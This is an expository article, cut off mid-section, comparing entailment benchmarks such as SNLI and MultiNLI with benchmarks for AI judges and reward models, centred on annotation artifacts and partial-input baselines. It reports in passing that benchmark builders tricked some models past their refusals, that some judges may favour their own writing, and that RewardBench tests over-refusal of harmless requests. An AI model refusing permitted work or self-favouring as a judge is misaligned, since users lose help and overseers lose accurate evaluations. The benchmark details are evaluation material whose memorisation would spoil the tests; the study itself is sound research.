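# What the history of entailment benchmarks suggests about tests of AI judges

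## What entailment tests and judge tests ask

One text entails another if someone who reads the first would conclude that the second is true. Since 2005 researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with known answers) to measure how well computer systems recognise this relation, called textual entailment. A newer family of benchmarks, which has grown since 2023, tests AI judges, models that evaluate the responses of AI systems, for instance by picking the better of two. In both kinds of test, the system reads short texts and gives a verdict, and its score is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. Researchers have had almost two decades longer to find out what a high score means on entailment tests than on judge tests.

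### The entailment task

An item in an entailment test has a premise and a hypothesis. The system decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

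- "There are animals outdoors." This is entailment, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This is neutral. The dogs might be puppies and there might be a stick, but the premise settles neither.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is a contradiction, because the dogs can't run and sit at once.

The research literature has two names for the task, recognising textual entailment (RTE) and natural language inference (NLI), and most authors use them interchangeably.

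Even the contradiction in that example depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe one event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe two. Neither convention works for every pair. Under a strict same-event rule, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today."

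The neutral label is the loosest of the three. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes it as covering logically different cases: sentences on unrelated topics, hypotheses that add detail to the premise (the puppies and the stick), and inferences that fail because of how people use language in context.

Entailment benchmarks have mostly required less certainty than linguists do. In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B only if B is true under every interpretation that makes A true, as Poliak (2020) explains in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini used a looser definition when they organised the first public entailment competition for PASCAL, a European research network. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005),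 a text entails a hypothesis if a reader can infer the hypothesis from the text "as would typically be interpreted by people", with ordinary background knowledge allowed. Very probable inferences count as true. For example, one item mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been wounded that May and died the following year, but the organisers marked the item as true because nobody would read the sentence that way. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) later made probability part of the definition in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, which requires that a human reader can infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

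*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this standard "entailment by democracy" and separates three kinds of inference that it combines. Formal entailment holds whatever the non-logical words mean. Semantic entailment depends on those meanings, as when "Tom is thin" guarantees that Tom is not overweight. Implicature is what a sentence suggests without guaranteeing it, as when "some of the students passed" suggests that some failed. A typical reader draws all three without distinguishing them. Measuring this is reasonable if the aim is to model everyday reading, but the answer key then records a judgement about readers, and benchmarks can differ on what counts as entailment. The annotation rules for Hebrew items in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) require that the hypothesis must be true given the premise, and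 state that "sounds likely" is not entailment. It is unclear whether the cardinal's death would meet that requirement. Two decades after the first competition, *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) still describes the logical properties of the task as "poorly understood and often mischaracterized".

### Why one task was supposed to stand for many

The organisers of the 2005 entailment challenge started from a practical problem, that people can express the same meaning in many ways and almost every language application has to cope with this. A question-answering program asked what Peugeot manufactures must find the answer in a sentence about a visit to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory". A summarisation program should drop a sentence that other sentences in the summary already entail. A correct machine translation and a reference translation should entail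 each other. Yet each research community built its own methods and tested them inside its own application, so nobody could compare the methods directly, and good ideas didn't spread between communities.

Entailment looked like a problem that many applications shared. If researchers could test it as a separate task, they could measure progress on it once for everyone. PASCAL's organisers hoped that the work would eventually produce entailment "engines", modules that any application could use, much as applications already shared programs for analysing grammar. They warned that scores on the first dataset would not directly predict performance in any particular application.

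The larger claim, that entailment could measure language understanding in general, is plausible because a system that understands a sentence should know what follows from it and what it rules out. It is hard to think of any part of a sentence's meaning that never affects either. Bowman and colleagues call entailment and contradiction central to all aspects of meaning in language. For some years the field acted on this view. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) recall in *Lost in Inference* that entailment scores were a popular way to decide whether one model understood language better than another.

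However, even if every kind of understanding could show up in some entailment item, the items in a given benchmark may not test every kind. Poliak makes the related complaint that a single accuracy score indicates how often a system was right, but not which sorts of inference it can make.

### Judges and reward models

A judge is any model that people use to evaluate responses. Some judges are reward models, which take a prompt (the user's request) and a response, and return a number that is higher for better responses. Others are prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed in ordinary language to compare or grade responses.

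*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of prompted judges. It describes three formats. The judge can compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution, which helps in mathematics. In one comparison, a user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One assistant repeats phrases about the money supply, while the other explains effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, picks the second answer and gives its reasons in a short paragraph.

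A reward model gives no reasons. Its training data are usually preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, of which one carries the label "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Training has to turn these comparisons into scores for single responses, and the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the usual form. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, then

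P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that A wins is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or roughly 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). With the scores above, it is about 0.31 if A is the chosen response and 1.31 if B is. The penalty is larger for a confident mistake than for a narrow one.

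A Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 2 is better than one that scores 1, but it isn't necessarily good. Giving each response a single score also forces a consistent ranking. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they weigh different qualities in each comparison, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

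### Accuracy and chance

Scoring a judge on preference pairs is simple. The gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, is the chosen response. The judge is right if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and accuracy is the fraction of pairs on which that happens. Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Bradley–Terry probability for chosen | Verdict |
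|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% | right |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 52% | right |
| 3 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 99% | right |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 43% | wrong |

Accuracy is three out of four, or 75%. The correct result on pair 2, where the two scores are close, counts as much as the one on pair 3, where they are far apart. Accuracy on an entailment test is calculated the same way, using labels instead of score comparisons.

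An accuracy figure means little without knowing how well random guessing would do. Guessing gets one third right when three labels are equally common, as in most modern entailment tests, and one half right on preference pairs. Malik and colleagues mostly use one chosen response and three rejected ones, which lowers chance accuracy to one quarter and allows a wider gap between the scores of a guesser and a strong judge. An accuracy of 60% is 10 points above chance on pairs, about 27 points above it on three balanced labels, and 35 points above it when picking one response from four.

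The balance of labels also matters. When Bowman and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "not entailment" label, a system that always gave that answer scored 66%. Small tests add noise. The first entailment competition had 800 test pairs, half of them true, and an entry needed more than 53.5% to beat random guessing at the usual 5% significance level. Most entries scored between 50% and 60%, and several could not be distinguished from guessing.

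### How alike the two tasks are

Entailment tests and judge tests have much the same design. An entailment system assesses a hypothesis against a premise, and a judge assesses a response against a prompt. The correct answers often come from people's verdicts, and otherwise from models or automatic checks. Researchers then reduce the results on a large and varied set of items to one accuracy figure and use it to rank systems.

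Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*. They argue that entailment and reward modelling are mathematically the same task, because both amount to learning a function that takes two texts and returns a score. The criterion is objective logical truth in entailment and human preference in reward modelling. They are inconsistent about which task contains the other. The main text presents entailment as a basic form of reward modelling, while an appendix presents reward modelling as a special case of entailment.

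The two kinds of test do share the formula, but this is weak support for the claim because the formula fits any task that scores one text against another, including ranking web pages for a search query. It also implies that a preference is a property of one prompt and one response, whereas the usual label comes from comparing two responses. Most importantly, it implies that the criterion can change while the task stays the same. The prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't make "Canberra" true, and a good response nearly always contains things that the prompt does not, so most helpful answers would be neutral by the entailment standard.

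"Objective logical truth" also describes the entailment side poorly. Ning and colleagues illustrate the task with a woman who has "a very big grin" and the hypothesis that she is very happy, along with the explanation that a grin suggests happiness. A typical reader would infer this, but the inference could be wrong, since people also grin for photographs. If anything, the two tasks are more alike than the paper suggests, because both answer keys rest on human judgement.

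Their direct test used 800 items from e-SNLI, a version of Bowman and colleagues' corpus with written explanations. They measured each model's confidence that an item was entailment. Then they presented the same items as prompts and responses, asked whether "the answer is correct", and defined entailment as the preferred outcome. The two confidences tracked each other closely, with an R² of 0.85 to 0.90 (1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly). This result is less impressive than it looks, because that definition made the two tasks the same question in different words, and the test did not measure human preference.

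The paper's more informative results cover eight combinations of model and method. Their accuracy ranged from 52% to 92% on e-SNLI, and their average accuracy on two sets of real preference data ranged from 51% to 61%. The systems ranked in roughly the same order on both. Systems that are better at entailment therefore seem to be somewhat better judges, although the eight differ in several ways at once. But the range was 40 points on entailment and only about 10 on preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that entailment and judging are the same task.

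Entailment tests and judge tests differ most in how the tested systems are used afterwards. Researchers mostly used entailment benchmarks to compare systems, and Poliak notes that competition for the top score largely displaced the original plan to use entailment as a diagnostic for other applications. Judges are put to use after the test, and their mistakes can end up in other models. Malik and colleagues list the main uses of reward models, which supply the training signal when developers tune a language model towards responses that people prefer, filter training data, and pick the winner in best-of-n selection, where a system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

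Developers who choose an AI judge by its benchmark score assume that the score measures how well it judges. Entailment researchers once trusted their benchmark scores in the same way, but by 2024 Madaan and colleagues could find only one release paper for a large language model, GPT-3's, that reported an entailment result. Are the scores of AI judges open to the same failures that researchers found behind high entailment scores? Are the two kinds of test similar enough for the history of entailment benchmarks to show where to look?

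## How the test items were written and labelled

People or programs supply both the texts and the gold label of a test item, and it matters which comes first. If an annotator is asked to write a false sentence, its wording may reveal the label. An annotator who labels a finished sentence can make a mistake, but can't change the wording. Many of the shortcuts that researchers later found in entailment benchmarks arose because annotators wrote sentences to fit a label they had been given.

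### Entailment items before 2015

Linguists wrote the first well-known test set, FraCaS, in 1996 as part of a European project on computational semantics. Each of its 346 problems tests one kind of inference, such as one that depends on plurals, comparatives or words like "every" and "most". In the first problem, the premise is that an Italian became the world's greatest tenor, and the question is whether there was an Italian who did so. The correct answer is yes. Poliak says the aim was to find out which types of reasoning a system can perform. The linguists knew which answer they wanted when they wrote each problem, so accidental clues could have slipped into the wording. This hardly mattered in practice, because 346 problems are too few to train a system that would pick up the linguists' habits.

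The PASCAL challenges, which began in 2005, took their material from applications. Poliak lists seven for the first challenge: question answering, information extraction, information retrieval, machine translation, reading comprehension, paraphrase acquisition and the comparison of related documents. For the second challenge, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues based most pairs on the output of real systems (*The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*). According to a description on VideoLectures, a site that hosts recorded talks, the pairs corresponded to both successes and failures of such applications.

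Annotators could use programs' errors to write pairs in which the text doesn't support the hypothesis. Suppose a question-answering program finds a sentence about Peugeot's car factory and wrongly concludes that Peugeot makes aeroplanes. An annotator can turn this answer into the hypothesis "Peugeot manufactures aeroplanes" without having to invent an error. True pairs could come about in the same way. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) reproduces one from the third challenge, in which the text reports a collision between a bus and a truck and the hypothesis is "30 die in a bus collision in Uganda".

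Annotators may have had more freedom with some of the material. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a Turkish counterpart of the RTE data, describes annotators who wrote or edited a hypothesis for each text, aiming for either a statement that the text supports or a plausible one that it does not. Two annotators then labelled each pair, and the project settled their disagreements. If any of the original annotators worked this way, their RTE hypotheses also had an intended label from the start.

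The RTE sets, which Bowman and colleagues put at fewer than a thousand examples each, were too small to train the neural networks that researchers wanted to test by the 2010s. SICK (2014) reached about 10,000 pairs by using rules to generate variants of photograph and video captions, for instance by adding a negation or replacing a word with a synonym. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, then chose a label for each pair of sentences. According to Bowman and colleagues, the partly automatic construction introduced spurious patterns. One possible source is the rule that inserts "no" or "not". It tends to produce contradictions, so a system that looks only for negation will label many of them correctly.

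### One caption, three sentences

Bowman and colleagues wanted a corpus written entirely by people and large enough for neural networks. Their Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. Nearly all the premises are captions from Flickr30k, an earlier crowdsourced collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photographs.

A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one caption without its photograph, along with three empty text fields. The first field was for another caption that was definitely true of the photograph, the second for one that might be true, and the third for one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction items. The label therefore came from the field the worker typed in, and for most of the corpus nobody looked at the finished pair and classified it. The procedure was cheap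 and guaranteed equal numbers of each label.

About 2,500 workers took part, which comes to an average of 228 sentences each, written for 76 different captions. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so a worker who quickly thinks of an acceptable sentence earns more per hour. Under these conditions it makes sense to find a recipe for each field and keep using it. The sample items that Bowman and colleagues print suggest what such recipes look like:

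- For a true sentence, replace something specific with something general. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" becomes "Some men are playing a sport."
- For a sentence that might be true, add a detail that the caption doesn't mention. Two smiling men become two men who are laughing at "the cats playing on the floor".
- For a false sentence, choose an activity that rules out the one in the caption. A man who is inspecting a uniform becomes "The man is sleeping."

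The last recipe is especially easy to use because photographs mostly show people who are awake. "The man is sleeping" therefore contradicts nearly any caption about a man, and a worker hardly needs to read the caption to write it. The instructions may have encouraged all three recipes, since their own examples described the dogs in a caption as animals, as puppies chasing a stick and as pets on a couch. The project's help page warned workers against reusing the same sentence for many captions, which had happened in a few cases, but a worker could follow that rule and still use the same recipe every time.

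A habit doesn't have to be common to be informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "sleeping" occurs in 2% of contradictions and in 0.2% of the sentences with each of the other two labels. The labels are equally frequent, so a hypothesis that contains the word is a contradiction with probability

2 / (2 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 83%

A system can learn this regularity from the hypothesis alone. With 550,000 training pairs, it can learn thousands like it, including many that no person would notice.

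Bowman and colleagues checked their labels by showing about 57,000 of the pairs, a tenth of the corpus, to four more workers each, who chose a label without knowing what the writer had intended. Some workers in an early batch were guessing at random, so the researchers deleted that work and restricted the task to about 30 trusted people. A label became gold if at least three of the five people (the writer and the four validators) had chosen it. In one split case, the first sentence describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the second is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three people called the pair neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral.

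The gold label matched the label the writer intended for 91.2% of the pairs and differed from it for 6.8%. The other 2% had no majority label. All five people agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. Chance-corrected agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Every test pair went through this process, but more than 90% of the training pairs have only the writer's label.

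However, this kind of validation can't detect the habits. The validators saw both sentences when they judged whether a label was correct, and "The man is sleeping" does contradict the caption about the uniform. A corpus can have almost perfect labels and still contain hypotheses that reveal those labels without the premise. Researchers found this only when they ran a different test, in which they hid the premise.

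MultiNLI used the same protocol with more varied text. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, objected that image captions describe only concrete scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. They took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction, and asked workers to write the same three kinds of sentence for each premise. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can measure how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of text. The corpus has about 433,000 pairs.

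The validation figures are almost the same as SNLI's, with 58.2% of items unanimous and 92.6% matching the writer's intention. To discourage careless work, the project labelled 1% of the validation items itself and paid a $1 bonus for each matching answer. But only 387 people contributed, writing more than 1,100 sentences each on average, about five times as many as for SNLI. Williams and colleagues also checked whether workers had only lightly edited the premise, and found that few had, with just 0.9% of hypotheses being the premise with words deleted. This check compares each hypothesis with its own premise, so it too would miss a phrase that one worker uses for hundreds of different premises. Among the six randomly chosen items printed in the paper, both contradictions contain a negation ("didn't" in one, "No one" and "wasn't" in the other). Six items are too few to establish a pattern,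 and one of the neutral hypotheses also contains "not", but negating the premise is an obvious way to write a false sentence.

### Votes on finished responses

The usual way to make preference data is closer to the system-based part of RTE, and nobody deliberately writes a worse response. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench*, people see a prompt and usually two responses, then choose the better one or rate how much better it is.

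MT-Bench follows this pattern. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 questions themselves, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Every question has a follow-up. For example, the first task in one pair is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. These voters earned $20 for 20 questions and could skip a few if they were unsure.

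When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the person saw GPT-4's reasoning on the website and judged whether it was reasonable. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If any revised votes enter the gold labels, the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

People disagree when they vote on which response is better. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, argue that many preference labels record personal taste, such as a liking for longer answers, when neither response is really better. They cite agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and 63% for MT-Bench, against 50% for guessing. The MT-Bench comparison is unfair because the 63% counts ties as a third option, which puts chance at about 33%. Without ties, agreement is 81%. Still, a judge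 benchmark is hard to interpret if its labels are matters of taste. Since 2023, several groups have looked for pairs in which one response is definitely worse, and the easiest way to get such a pair is to create the worse response deliberately.

### Wrong responses made to order

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs with a single criterion, whether the response follows the instruction. For 100 "natural" pairs they took existing preference data and discarded or edited every case without a clear winner. The other 319 pairs are "adversarial", meaning that the wrong response should look attractive. The largest group, with 134 pairs, came about as follows:

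1. Take an instruction from a dataset and find another one in the same dataset that is similar but asks for something different.
2. Have a fairly weak model respond to the original instruction.
3. Take a response to the *other* instruction from a better source, such as a stronger model or a person.
4. Present both as responses to the original instruction. The plain response is right and the polished one is wrong.

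GPT-4 wrote the near-miss instruction for 92 further pairs, and for another 47 it wrote a response that was supposed to look good but be unhelpful. The researchers constructed 46 more by hand. They then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate pairs, showing each judge the two responses in both orders, and dropped a pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. Finally, they checked and edited the remaining pairs. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar's labels.

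The labels are therefore much cleaner than crowd votes, but in most of the adversarial set the more polished response is the wrong one. A judge that just picked the plainer response might do well on these pairs without reading the instruction, even though the usual worry is that judges favour polish. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 and Falcon all did worse than chance on the adversarial set. The filter nearly guarantees this result for ChatGPT. For the other two, the result suggests that they favour the same attractive features as ChatGPT.

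RewardBench (2024) absorbed LLMBar whole. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 pairs from existing datasets (by the sizes they list for each subset) and arranged them in four sections. They checked the pairs by hand or relied on checks by the earlier authors. The sections get their right and wrong responses in very different ways:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly pairs a strong model with a weak one. In the easiest subset the chosen response always comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. In another subset, Lambert and colleagues picked two models whose responses have almost the same average length, so that length would not give the answer away.
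- Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists of LLMBar's 419 pairs and 37 from MT-Bench.
- Safety (740 pairs) sets refusals against compliance. For some requests the refusal is right, and for others, which only sound dangerous, it is wrong. When no model refused one of the harmless requests, the researchers inserted a stock sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) has 984 pairs of a working program and one with a bug, often only one or two tokens (word fragments) apart. The other 447 set a reference solution to a mathematics problem, written by a person, against an incorrect solution from a version of GPT-4.

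The harmless requests in the Safety section prevent a judge from scoring perfectly by always preferring refusals. But there are only 250 of them, compared with 490 requests that a model should refuse. If the chosen responses to those 490 are all refusals, a judge that always prefers the refusal still gets about 66% of the section right.

In 2025 Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Around 70% of the prompts are messages from real users that had not appeared in earlier datasets, whereas RewardBench had mostly reused prompts from tests of language models. Most prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, and the responses come from a pool of 20 models.

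Several domains still use deliberately produced wrong responses. The largest, called Focus, has 495 prompts and adapts LLMBar's method. A language model rewrites a user's prompt so that it asks for something slightly different, and responses to the rewritten prompt are used as wrong responses to the original. One user asked for the reasons for and against dropping the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses discuss its effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. Malik and colleagues checked that this method works but did not verify each item. In the Factuality domain, more than half the items have wrong responses from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. In Safety, some of the wrong responses come from models that the researchers had to trick into complying.

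### Answers that a program can check

Another way to get clear labels is to have a model answer a hard question several times and check which answers are wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this for *JudgeBench*. They took questions with known answers from university-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. The researchers discarded questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and built 350 pairs from the rest, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

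The correct and incorrect responses deliberately come from the same model, because a judge could otherwise learn to tell two models apart by style and might also favour its own writing. The disadvantage is that GPT-4o in particular is unreliable on these questions, so the test may be unusually hard for it as a judge.

JudgeBench's checking program marked some correct solutions as wrong because of their formatting, so a judge could have matched the labels on those pairs by relying on format. Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, extract and check each answer, and removed responses on which the two checks differed. A subtler problem is that JudgeBench labels responses by their final answer. Bad reasoning sometimes ends in the right option on a multiple-choice question, and JudgeBench then counts that response as the better one.

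The scoring rule is stricter than that of most judge benchmarks. A prompted judge evaluates each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right on a quarter of the pairs, while one that picked a response at random and kept that choice after the swap would be right on half.

Two domains of RewardBench 2 work similarly. In Precise Instruction Following, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, and used a program to test whether the responses met it. All four responses to a prompt came from the same model, so that following the constraint isn't confused with general quality. In Math, strong models answered each question several times, and the most common answer became the provisional reference. The researchers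 then verified every item by hand because they did not trust automatic checks on mathematics.

### Which came first, the label or the text

The table lists the ten test sets. In the last column, "label" means that somebody wrote or generated text to fit a label, and "text" means that the text existed before anyone labelled it.

| Test set | Size | Premises or prompts | Hypotheses or responses | Gold label | Came first |
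|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS (1996) | 346 problems | Linguists | Linguists | Linguists | Label |
| RTE (from 2005) | Under 1,000 pairs per set | Texts from applications | System outputs, annotators | Annotators | Mostly text |
| SICK (2014) | About 10,000 pairs | Captions and rule-made variants | Captions and rule-made variants | Crowdworkers | Text |
| SNLI (2015) | 570,152 pairs | Photo captions | About 2,500 crowdworkers | Writer's task, plus four votes on a tenth of pairs | Label |
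| MultiNLI (2017) | About 433,000 pairs | Ten genres of English | Crowdworkers (387 contributors) | Writer's task, plus four votes on test and development pairs | Label |
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 questions, about 3,000 votes | Its authors | Six models | 58 people | Text |
| LLMBar (2023) | 419 pairs | Existing datasets | Models and people, with edits by its authors | Its authors | Label for 319 pairs |
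| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 pairs | Existing datasets | Models, people, buggy programs | Varies by subset, with manual checks | Mixed |
| JudgeBench (2024) | 350 pairs | Exams, puzzles, contests | GPT-4o | Known answers and a checking program | Text |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 prompts | About 70% new user prompts | 20 models, some people | Models, programs and people, by domain | Mixed |

SNLI's pattern is common among the judge benchmarks. It applies to three quarters of LLMBar. In RewardBench, LLMBar's adversarial pairs and the programs into which people deliberately inserted errors make up about 44% of the total. In RewardBench 2, the Focus domain and the instructed errors in Factuality account for about 40% of the prompts, before counting safety items. MT-Bench and JudgeBench don't share the pattern.

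The judge benchmarks resemble SNLI only partly. SNLI included hundreds of thousands of training pairs written by the same workers as the test items, so systems could learn those workers' habits. The judge benchmarks are test sets, and developers normally train reward models on other data. A quirk in LLMBar's wrong responses helps a judge only if the judge already tends to prefer responses without it, or if its developers train it on similar material.

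Text written before it is labelled can also contain patterns that give away the label. The SICK sentences existed before workers labelled them, but the rules used to create them still left patterns. Wrong answers that a model produces by accident may also differ from its right ones in length or confidence. The problem arises whenever right and wrong responses differ systematically in something other than quality. This can happen because people wrote the responses to fit a label, or because the right and wrong responses came from different sources.

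RewardBench's mathematics subset does this, since people wrote all the chosen solutions and a model wrote all the rejected ones. Lambert and colleagues report that a reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters picked the correct solution 95% of the time, while a version of GPT-4 did so 76% of the time and another small reward model 4%. A judge that knew no mathematics and had no other preference would score about 50%, so the model that scored 4% almost always preferred something about the incorrect solutions. Mathematical ability can't easily explain either small model's score. The most likely explanation is that both reacted to the difference between human and machine writing, with the first preferring human writing and the second preferring machine writing. Lambert and colleagues did not test this directly, and the GPT-4 score comes from a different procedure.

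While building their Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared versions in which the wrong responses contained natural errors, errors that models had been told to make, or both. Reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors, from which Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at detecting instructed errors. Perhaps models told to be wrong leave recognisable traces, as SNLI's workers did. But the instructed errors may simply have been more blatant, which would be a legitimate reason for those items to be easier. The final version mixes both kinds because natural errors alone would have yielded too few items.

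## Answering correctly without reading the whole item

Researchers can easily check whether wording gives away a label by hiding part of each item and counting how many labels a system still gets right. An entailment label describes the relation between two sentences, so a system that sees only one of them, the hypothesis, should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. If it does better, the hypotheses contain artifacts, which are features that predict the gold label but aren't part of the ability being tested. Researchers call a system that sees only part of each item a partial-input baseline. For entailment this is usually a hypothesis-only baseline, and for judges it is a response-only baseline, which sees the responses but not the prompt.

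### Entailment labels without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained the fastText classifier on hypotheses alone. It treats a text as an unordered collection of single words and two-word sequences, so it can hardly perform anything like inference. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres included in the training data and 52.3% on genres that weren't, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

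"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. That is a little too strong, because guessing among the three labels already gets about a third of the items right. If a classifier can tell the label for a share s of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/3. By this rough calculation, accuracies of 67% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI mean that the hypothesis reveals the label for about 50% of SNLI items and 31% of MultiNLI items.

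To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. In the invented example of the last section, "sleeping" occurs in 2% of contradictions and 0.8% of all hypotheses, so the fraction is 2.5 and the PMI is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count first, which kept very rare words from topping the list. The words they found fit the recipes that a hurried worker would use:

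- Entailed hypotheses contain generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague quantities such as "some" and "at least".
- Neutral hypotheses contain added detail, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", and reasons introduced by "because".
- Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contain "sleeping", and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

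"Animals" and "outdoors" both occur in the example from SNLI's instructions. The classifier did well by combining many weak cues. The five words that most strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of contradictions, and in MultiNLI the highest figure is 7.6%.

Hypothesis length is another cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Adding a detail to make a hypothesis neutral takes extra words, while a worker can often write an entailed one by deleting words from the premise.

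Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the best entailment systems of the time benefited from the cues. They split each test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. They then tested three systems that read both sentences.

| System | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
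|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The systems score 21 to 23 points lower on hard items than on easy ones in SNLI, and 24 to 30 points lower in the familiar genres of MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues infer that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. This inference is probably right, but the hard items aren't a neutral sample. The classifier chose a wrong label for every one, so any cues they contain tend to favor a wrong label. A system that uses cues even a little will do worse on these items than on items with no cues. The systems also score well above chance on the hard items, so they seem to have learned something besides these cues.

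Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If a benchmark's builders remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new artifact. They also lose items that test something real, such as whether a model knows that a dog is an animal. Because the problem is the uneven distribution of words across labels, Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues instead of trying to eliminate them.

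The problem extended beyond these two corpora. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) hid the premise in ten entailment datasets and, on several of them, still scored higher than they would have by always guessing the most common label. The ten included datasets whose builders had converted older material automatically or had asked people to label existing sentences.

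### Cues that need both sentences

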